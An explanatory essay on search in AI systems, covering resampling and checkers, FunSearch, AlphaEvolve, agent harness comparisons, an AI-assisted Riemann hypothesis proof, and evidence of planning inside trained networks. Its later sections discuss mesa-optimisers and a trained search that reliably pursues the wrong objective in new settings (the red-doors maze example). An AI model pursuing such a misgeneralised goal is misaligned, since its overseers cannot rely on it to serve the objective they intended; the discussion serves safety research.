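More tries can make accepted answers less reliable. Suppose the model solves half the problems with probability 0.2 per try and never solves the others, and the checker accepts 1% of wrong answers. An answer accepted on the first try is right 92% of the time. By the 21st try, the system has already accepted answers to nearly all the solvable problems, so an answer accepted then is right only 19% of the time. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) models this trade-off for programming tasks. When the penalty for a wrong answer was ten times the reward for a right one, the best number of tries was zero for almost all the models tested.

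### FunSearch

FunSearch, a Google DeepMind system, builds on its earlier attempts. *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023) applies it to the *cap set problem*. The aim is to choose as many lists of *n* digits as possible, using only the digits 0, 1 and 2, so that no three of the chosen lists add up to a multiple of 3 in every position. With two digits, the largest possible set has four lists, such as 00, 01, 10 and 11.

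With eight digits there are 6,561 lists, and far too many possible sets of lists to try them all. But checking one set is easy, because a computer can quickly go through the roughly 22 million groups of three in a set of 512 lists.

The researchers wrote a program that adds lists in order of priority and skips any that would break the rule. The model wrote only the function that sets the priorities. FunSearch scored each function by the size of the set it produced, then gave the model two stored functions, favouring those with high scores and short code, and prompted it to write another. It kept several separate populations of functions. Every four hours it emptied the worse half of the populations and restarted each with a top function from one of the surviving populations.

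FunSearch found a set of 512 lists, larger than any previously known, but only 4 of 140 runs reached that size, so each run was like a single try with about a 3% chance of success. At that rate, a team that stopped after ten runs would miss the discovery about three times in four.

Romera-Paredes and colleagues regard the model mainly as a source of varied, valid programs that occasionally contain an interesting idea. Their results did not depend much on which model they used, provided it was trained on enough code. Older evolutionary methods changed programs at random, using operations that people had to design for each problem.

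People also contributed to FunSearch's results. On a related problem about how fast cap sets grow, FunSearch raised the best lower bound from 2.2180 to 2.2184. The researchers then read its program, noticed a symmetry in the solution, and restricted the search to symmetric solutions, which raised the bound to 2.2202. Most of the improvement came after they restricted the search.

### One AlphaEvolve cycle

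AlphaEvolve, which Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, present as FunSearch's successor, can edit whole files and typically needs thousands of samples instead of millions. They illustrate it with a program that trains an image classifier. A person first marks the parts of the program that may change and supplies a function that scores the results. Each cycle then has six steps:

1. AlphaEvolve picks a program to improve from its database, plus others as inspiration. In the example, the chosen program classifies 86.2% of images correctly and an earlier one 79.6%.
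2. It combines these programs, their scores and some instructions into a prompt.
3. A language model replies with edits, each consisting of a passage to find and its replacement. Here the edits enlarge the classifier from three blocks to six and change how it adjusts its weights during training.
4. AlphaEvolve applies the edits to create a new program.
5. An evaluator runs the new program and scores it. It can start with cheap tests and drop programs that fail them.
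6. AlphaEvolve stores the new program and its scores in the database, where later cycles can pick it.

Step 5 measures whether a larger classifier works better, so the model doesn't have to predict it. The database also preserves some variety, because a lower-scoring program may contain an idea that proves useful later.

AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. The previous best, from a method Volker Strassen published in 1969, was 49. The evaluator scored each program by the lowest number of multiplications it reached and by how often it reached that number from different random starts. A program could therefore raise its score without breaking a record, which let the search build on partial improvements.

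Novikov and colleagues removed one part of the system at a time to measure what each contributed, averaging three runs. Without evolution, the model received the same initial program every time, and results were worse on both problems they tested, matrix multiplication and packing spheres around a central one. Leaving background information out of the prompt also worsened results on both. Using only a small model, or letting the system change only one function, worsened results on matrix multiplication. In FunSearch, showing the model two earlier programs worked better than showing it one, and showing it more added little.

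These tests show that each part helped when all the others were present. They don't show that evolution would beat a well-designed simpler method.

### Evolution against simple sampling

*Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) compares two simple methods, mainly with ShinkaEvolve, an open-source system similar to AlphaEvolve. The first method draws programs independently and keeps the best. The second, sequential sampling, also shows the model a random selection of earlier programs that ran successfully, whatever their scores. On the mathematical problems, every method had a budget of $20 per problem and the same minimal instructions.

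| Task and evolutionary system | Problems | Independent sampling did at least as well | Sequential sampling did at least as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematical bounds, ShinkaEvolve | 9 | 4 | 6 |
| Optimisation puzzles, ShinkaEvolve | 10 | 8 | 8 |
| Machine learning competitions, AIDE | 10 | 2 | 6 |

ShinkaEvolve ran only once on each mathematical problem, so luck may have affected individual results. Sequential sampling also builds on earlier programs, as evolution does. Its advantage over independent sampling suggests that reusing earlier work helps, even without favouring the highest-scoring programs. However, in tests by ShinkaEvolve's developers, *ShinkaEvolve* (2025) did better with a weighted choice of which programs to build on than with random search.

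Differences in the instructions can easily distort such comparisons. ShinkaEvolve matched its published result in all three runs with its default prompt, which contains expert hints about packing circles into a square, but in only one of three with minimal instructions.

How people formulated the problem sometimes mattered more than the search method. On one problem from Fourier analysis, where lower is better, ShinkaEvolve and both simple methods improved the known bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521. When the researchers reformulated the problem to allow more kinds of solution, all three methods reached 0.3482, a further improvement about 20 times as large as the first.

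Selection can also reward luck. Gideoni and colleagues used search methods to design procedures for a small model to answer questions from AIME, an American maths competition. The methods picked whichever procedure scored best on the 2024 questions, but accuracy fell by more than 10% on the 2025 questions. A simple majority vote among several answers fell by only about 5% and did better than all the selected procedures. The 2025 questions may have been harder, but chance variation in the scores also contributed. The researchers' estimates imply that a procedure's score has a standard deviation of about 2.2 points when it answers each question three times. The top scorer among 50 equally good procedures would then look about 5 points better than it is. When the researchers retested the leading candidates more thoroughly before choosing, independent sampling found a procedure about as good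 as a majority vote.

*Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues, 2026) compared methods at higher cost and with a much stricter checker. The agents wrote proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The most elaborate agent, which combined a language model with evolutionary search and a specialised theorem prover, solved 9 of 353 open problems from a collection associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős.

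The researchers then gave those nine problems to a basic agent that wrote a proof, read Lean's error messages and tried again, and it solved all nine. The elaborate agent was two to five times cheaper on two of the problems but about twice as expensive on the others. With smaller language models, the basic agent solved none of the problems. The theorem prover by itself also solved none.

These nine problems therefore required a strong model but not evolution. The researchers did not run the basic agent on the 344 problems that the elaborate agent had not solved, so the comparison doesn't show which agent would solve more overall. The comparison also doesn't measure Lean's contribution, because all the agents used Lean.

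Lean also cannot check whether a formal statement expresses what mathematicians meant. On two of the problems, the elaborate agent first found proofs based on one meaning of "density". People then changed the statements to specify a different meaning, and the agent solved those versions too.

### Changing the model or the software around it

A similar question about credit arises for AI agents that carry out tasks on a computer. The software around the model, called a *harness* or scaffold, gives it tools, returns the results of its commands and decides when to stop. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Right Fit*, tested combinations of models and harnesses, including these four on 63 difficult command-line tasks:

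| Model | OpenHands harness | PI harness |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 57.1% | 30.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 49.2% | 60.3% |

GPT-6 Astra in OpenHands scored 19 points higher than Claude Opus 5 in PI. The model's contribution to that difference depends on whether the model or the harness is changed first. Starting from Claude in PI, changing the model first adds 30 points, and changing the harness then subtracts 11. Changing the harness first adds 27 points, and changing the model then subtracts 8.

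Averaging the two orders attributes 11 points to the model and 8 to the harness, but these figures describe only these four combinations, and a third harness could change them. Fixed shares make sense only if changing the model has the same effect in every harness.

Li and colleagues found a likely reason for part of the interaction. PI sets no default time limit on commands, so a command that hangs can block the agent indefinitely. GPT-6 Astra set its own limits on most commands in PI. OpenHands causes a different problem for some models, because it stops an agent that keeps repeating the same failed action. This ended 55 runs, 48 of them with Kimi K3.

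Claude's 8-point lead in OpenHands amounts to five tasks and could easily be chance. The change from that lead to a 30-point deficit is about three times its standard error, so it is harder to attribute to chance, although it is one of the largest differences among many comparisons.

Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, reran agents with nothing changed to measure how much results vary by chance. On 45 difficult programming tasks, changing the harness typically altered the outcome of 13% of tasks, the same share as rerunning the agent unchanged. On a larger set of tasks, 8 of 12 differences between harnesses were within 5 points. But the OpenCode harness trailed the other two by 8 to 9 points with one model, and it led one of them by 14 points on the difficult tasks with another model.

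Changing the model had a larger effect in that study than changing the harness. The weakest model passed 10 to 15 of the 45 difficult tasks, depending on the harness and the run, while Claude Opus 5.5 passed 36 to 38. The harness would have seemed more important if the study had compared only models of similar ability. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites a case in which a different harness cut Claude Sonnet 4.5's score from 68% to 34%.

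*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) found that the effect of the harness differed between models, with the largest gap, 28 points, occurring with Opus, the most capable Anthropic model in the test. This did not match the paper's preregistered prediction that weaker models would depend more on their harness.

Interactions are not always large. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) compared three models in three harness settings on long AI research tasks, and the models ranked in the same order in every setting. *More Is Not Always Better* (2026) tested all 32 combinations of five harness components with a small model on one set of questions. The sum of the components' separate effects explained about 92% of the variation in scores, and it predicted combinations left out of the calculation better than a formula that included pairwise interactions. In that setting, researchers could reasonably credit each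 component with a fixed number of points.

### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. He found it with the company's model Claude. According to his account, summarised in MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), he steered the work, starting with an easier version of the problem and then moving to a setting where he hoped to combine two ideas. Near the end, Claude made a suggestion that he considers crucial.

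The third contributor was Lean. Alpöge released the proof as about 17 million lines of Lean code. Written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages, which would take about 520 days to read at a page a minute for eight hours a day. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that all 175,187 files had passed Lean's checks by the next day. A second, independently written checker also found no errors. Lean could not confirm that the formal statement matched the Riemann hypothesis, so people had to check that.

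Alpöge's account describes who did what, but not how much each contribution mattered, because nobody has repeated the search with a different mathematician, another model or less guidance. Other AI results have needed much less human help. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) summarises a *Quanta Magazine* article by Konstantin Kakaes, who contrasts Alpöge's months of work with the 377 mathematical results that OpenAI released in October, most of which came from a single prompt. Those results show that close guidance is often unnecessary, but they don't show that Claude could have proved the Riemann hypothesis without it.

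## Trained networks: was the planning done in training or is it done inside?

AlphaEvolve and similar systems search while they run. Training a neural network is also a search, in which a program repeatedly adjusts the network's *parameters*, numbers that its behaviour depends on, to improve its results. This search usually ends before anyone uses the network. A trained network may act well because training stored good responses in it, or because training produced a network that searches for good actions itself.

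Suppose a network guides a robot to food in ten buildings. At each entrance the robot must turn left or right, and one route is shorter. Network A stores ten answers, one per building. Network B reads the floor plan, measures both routes and picks the shorter one. Both choose the shorter route in all ten buildings, so an observer can't tell them apart by their choices. In an eleventh building, B still finds the shorter route, but A has no stored answer and may do no better than chance. Many real networks probably fall between the two, because they respond to a new case much as they did to similar ones.

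### What counts as an optimiser

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines an optimiser as a system that internally searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score high on an explicitly represented objective. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle but is not an optimiser, because its designer did the searching, by comparing possible designs. Under this definition, network B is an optimiser and network A is not.

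Hubinger and colleagues call the training algorithm the *base optimiser*. If the network it produces is also an optimiser, they call it a *mesa-optimiser*, from a Greek word for "below". They compare this to evolution, which selected organisms for reproduction and produced human brains that pursue goals of their own. Some people, for example, decide not to have children because that serves their goals.

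Flint (2020), in *The ground of optimization*, defines an *optimising system* as one that moves towards a small set of target states from a much larger set of starting states, and keeps doing so when disturbed. This definition avoids dividing the world into an optimiser and the thing it optimises. One example is a program that calculates the square root of 2 by repeatedly improving an estimate. If someone overwrites the estimate halfway through, the program still arrives at 1.414. A tree with a branch cut off still grows to full size, although no separate part of the tree does the optimising. The bottle cap fails this test too, because water that gets outside the bottle has no tendency to return.

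A double auction with ZI-C traders nearly meets Flint's definition, because many different sequences of bids lead to high efficiency. But the auction cannot recover from displacement if the rules forbid resale.

In *Selection vs Control*, Demski (2019) objects that Hubinger and colleagues' definition covers only selection, one of two kinds of optimisation. In *selection*, a process tries many options, gets feedback on each and keeps the best. In *control*, a system gets only one attempt, and each action affects what it can do next, as with a heat-seeking missile. A chess program does both, because it searches through many possibilities before making a move it cannot take back. Demski warns that a powerful controller might pursue a harmful outcome even without an internal search.

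The table compares the three accounts. The entries for Flint come from applying his definition to these cases.

| System | Hubinger and colleagues | Flint | Demski |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Not an optimiser, because it does not search | An optimising system, together with the heater and the room | Control |
| Evolution | An optimiser | An optimising system where populations adapt again after a disturbance | Selection |
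| Trained network | An optimiser only if it searches internally | An optimising system only if it and its surroundings return to a target after a disturbance | Control when it acts in the world, perhaps with selection inside |

*Defining optimization* notes that researchers have not agreed on a formal definition. Hubinger and colleagues' definition is useful for predicting what a network will do in unfamiliar surroundings because it distinguishes network A from network B, but applying it requires looking inside the network.

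### Plans in a network that plays Sokoban

In the puzzle game Sokoban, a player pushes boxes onto marked squares in a small maze. The player cannot pull a box, so one careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied a network that had learned the game by trial and error, without a built-in model of how moves change the board. They would call the network's behaviour planning only if it formed plans, evaluated them by predicting their consequences, and acted on them.

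The researchers looked for plans with *linear probes*, simple formulas that extract information from a network's *activations*, the numbers it computes while running. For each square, one probe predicted the direction from which the player would next enter it, and another predicted which way the player would next push a box off it. Each probe used only the 32 activations for that square in one layer, so it could do little to solve the puzzle itself. The probes did much better than similar probes given only the board. Their combined predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets, and became more accurate when the researchers made the network wait five turns before moving.

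Probes can find information that a network never uses, so Bush and colleagues also edited the plans. They built levels with a short route, which the network normally took, and a long one. They changed the network's activations to represent "never" along the short route and a move towards the start of the long one. An edit succeeded if the network solved the level by the long route. They tested 200 levels for the player's route and 200 for a box's route, and compared the probes' patterns with random ones.

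| Layer edited | Player's route, probe pattern | Player's route, random pattern | Box's route, probe pattern | Box's route, random pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Random patterns worked surprisingly often, so part of the effect may come from disturbing the network at all. The differences are still large enough to show that the network acts on these plans. The evidence that it evaluates them is weaker, because it consists mainly of examples in which a predicted route changed after it ran into an obstacle.

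In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) worked out much of the mechanism in a similar network. They found that 59 of its 96 channels (each a set of activations covering the board) stored future routes. Erasing what these channels had carried over from the previous step cut the share of puzzles solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels. Doing the same to 37 randomly chosen route channels still cut it by 41.3%, so the larger number of route channels does not explain the difference.

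The network extends routes forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. Negative values at obstacles spread back along a route and remove it, and when two routes compete, the stronger one suppresses the other. This is good evidence that the network constructs its plans while playing. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) found that the network's thinking time did not track how many positions A*, a standard search algorithm, had to examine, so the network seems to plan differently from A*.

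Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that their network is a mesa-optimiser. Whether it meets Hubinger and colleagues' definition depends on how strictly one reads "explicitly represented". The network clearly plans, but no internal score for route length has been found. Training deducted 0.1 points for each move, yet the stored routes do not become weaker as they get longer. The network tends to take short routes because, as routes grow, the short ones usually connect a box to a target first.

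### Look-ahead in a chess network

The chess program Leela Chess Zero normally combines a neural network with an external search through possible moves. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), Jenner, Kapur and colleagues studied the network without that search. They chose about 22,500 puzzles that it solved but a weaker network did not. Each puzzle had a single best line of play, so the researchers knew which moves should follow.

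They then changed a detail of each position, such as adding or removing a piece, and copied the activations for one square from the changed position into the original. If this altered the network's choice, the square must have held information the network needed. The square the player would move to after the opponent's reply was unusually important. Replacing its activations in one middle layer lowered the log odds of the correct move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a 50% probability to 13%. The most influential of the 61 squares with no special role in the puzzle had an average effect of only 0.55, enough to reduce 50% to 37%.

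The network passes information between squares through about 1.5 million numbers called attention entries. In more than 10% of the puzzles, setting one of these entries to zero cut the odds of the correct move by more than a factor of four. That entry carried information from the later move's square back to the first move's square. A probe predicted the later move with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a network with random parameters.

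Jenner and colleagues chose puzzles likely to require looking ahead and did not test whether the network compares different lines of play. In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) found that the network can process information up to seven moves ahead and consider several sequences of moves, but that this depends strongly on the position.

A network can also find the right move and then play a different one. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) calculated which move Leela's network would choose if it stopped after each layer. They collected 8,648 puzzles in which the correct move ranked first at some intermediate layer but not in the final output. Look-ahead worked normally in these puzzles, but the last layers favoured safer moves. The correct solution involved a sacrifice in 87.3% of these puzzles.

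When Sandmann and colleagues adjusted the activations so that the opponent's threats had less influence on the network's choice of move, it solved 71.7% of these puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the same change led the network to solve 519 that it had previously failed and to fail 129 that it had previously solved. Leela's network therefore contains both learned habits and a form of look-ahead, the two things that separate network A from network B, and the habits sometimes override the look-ahead.

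### Rhymes planned in advance

A language model writes one piece at a time, usually a word or part of a word. To finish a rhyming couplet, it could choose the last word early and write a line that leads to it, or look for a rhyme when it reaches the end. *What's the plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 study by Jack Lindsey and colleagues of the model Claude 3.5 Haiku. After a first line about a man grabbing a carrot, the model wrote that his hunger was like "a starving rabbit". When the researchers suppressed its internal representation of "rabbit" before it began the line, it wrote "a powerful habit" instead, and the words leading up to the rhyme changed too.

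That study relied on a few examples from one private model. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) tested five open Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. They counted a representation as a plan only if it caused the model both to write a particular word or idea later and to choose earlier words that suited that word or idea.

One task was to complete "Someone who handles financial records is". A model has to anticipate "accountant" to know that the next word should be "an". Only the largest model chose "an" in more than 80% of the cases that needed it. Removing the representation of the planned word made "an" less likely, and strengthening that representation corrected many errors, even in some of the smaller models.

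Couplets gave weaker results. When Hanna and Ameisen changed the information about the rhyme at the end of the first line, the larger models switched to the new rhyme about 40% of the time. But the words they generated before the rhyme word did not make the new rhyme more likely. These models seem to have represented the required sound without choosing earlier words to lead up to it.

Maar and colleagues concluded that planning is universal in language models with at least a billion parameters, after testing 23 of them. In one test, they removed a couplet's first line and the last word of its second, then asked the model to supply that word again. The model produced the original rhyme more often than chance would predict, which suggests that the earlier words in the second line had set it up.

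In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) reached a narrower conclusion. In the largest models of three families, probes could read information about the coming rhyme at the line break, but only Gemma-3-27B used it there. Replacing that model's activations at the line break produced the new rhyme up to 63% of the time. The effect was close to zero in Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, which continued to rely on the last word of the first line.

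These findings conflict less than the conclusions drawn from them. Maar and colleagues intervened wherever the effect was largest, including at the last word of the first line, where changing how a model represents "fright" will change a later rhyme whether or not the model already represents "night". The stronger evidence for planning comes from the words before the rhyme, and the results there depend on the test. All these experiments used short texts and models with at most 70 billion parameters, so they are a poor guide to the strongest current models, which can also write out a plan before they answer.

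### Tests that need only behaviour

Often only the developer can examine a model's activations. In 2018 Laurent Orseau and colleagues proposed a test that uses only a system's behaviour. It compares two descriptions of the system. One treats it as a *device* and lists its response to each input, while the other treats it as an *agent* and states what it optimises. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each description.

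A simplified version works for the robot. Ten left-or-right answers can form 2¹⁰ = 1,024 lists, so if all lists are equally likely, the correct one has a probability of 1/1,024. Suppose an agent is equally likely to have any of eight goals, and only the goal of reaching food quickly predicts all ten turns. Under the agent description, the turns then have a probability of 1/8. If both descriptions were equally likely at first, the agent description is now 128 times as likely as the list description.

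Networks A and B get the same result because they made the same turns, so the test identifies the more compact description of the behaviour, regardless of what happens inside the network. The test also needs varied evidence. If the robot had entered one building ten times, the list would need only one answer, with a probability of 1/2, and the agent description would do no better if half of the eight goals lay to the left.

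Zachary Kenton and colleagues proposed a causal test in 2022. Roughly, they define an agent as a system that would adapt its behaviour if its actions affected the world differently. If someone blocks the shorter route in the first building, network B reads the new floor plan and turns the other way, while network A makes the same turn as before. But if training resumes, the training program will replace A's stored answer, so A together with its training program does adapt.

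David Abel and colleagues argued in 2025 that agency always depends on such choices about how to describe a system, including where to draw its boundary. Whether network A adapts depends on whether the training program counts as part of the system. The dispute over whether the no-loss constraint belongs to the market or to the trader came from a similar choice about where to draw the boundary.

In 2024 Matt MacDermott and colleagues introduced a measure of how goal-directed a system is. It starts from an imaginary chooser that usually picks whatever serves a given goal best but sometimes makes mistakes. The researchers adjust how often it makes mistakes to fit the real system, then measure how much better it predicts the system's choices than random guessing does. If there are two options, every correct turn is worth the same and the system turns correctly a share *q* of the time, with *q*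 at least one half, the score is

1 + *q* log₂ *q* + (1 − *q*) log₂(1 − *q*).

The measure does not distinguish the two networks in the ten familiar buildings, where *q* is 1 for both and both score the maximum of 1. In new buildings, B still scores 1, but A scores 0 if it gets only half the turns right. If A gets 80% right because some new buildings resemble old ones, it scores about 0.28.

### What carries over to a new setting

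Network A's success depended on the match between its stored answers and ten particular buildings, much as the bends in the path of Simon's ant depended on the beach. Network A loses that match when it is moved to other buildings, but Network B can still search there if it can read the floor plans.

Even a network that does search may not handle unfamiliar problems without modification. Taufeeque and colleagues' Sokoban network had trained only on 10 × 10 boards. The researchers got it to solve a 40 × 40 level by applying a factor of 1.4 to the parameters that extend its routes, which made long routes more stable. In Leela's network, look-ahead still worked in the unusual positions that Sandmann and colleagues collected, but tendencies that suited ordinary games overrode the result.

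A trained program's search may also work in new situations but pursue the wrong objective. Hubinger and colleagues imagine a program that is rewarded for reaching doors in mazes where every door is red. In a new maze with blue doors and other red objects, it might still head for the doors, or it might navigate skilfully to the red objects. Training could not distinguish between these objectives because both earned the same reward. A program that searches could therefore reliably reach the wrong place in a new maze, where one that had only memorised its old mazes would probably get lost.

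A developer can test for these two failures separately. Putting the robot in new buildings, with everything else unchanged, would show whether it can still find a route. If the food had always been next to a red sign, moving the sign away from the food would show whether the robot was looking for the food or the sign.
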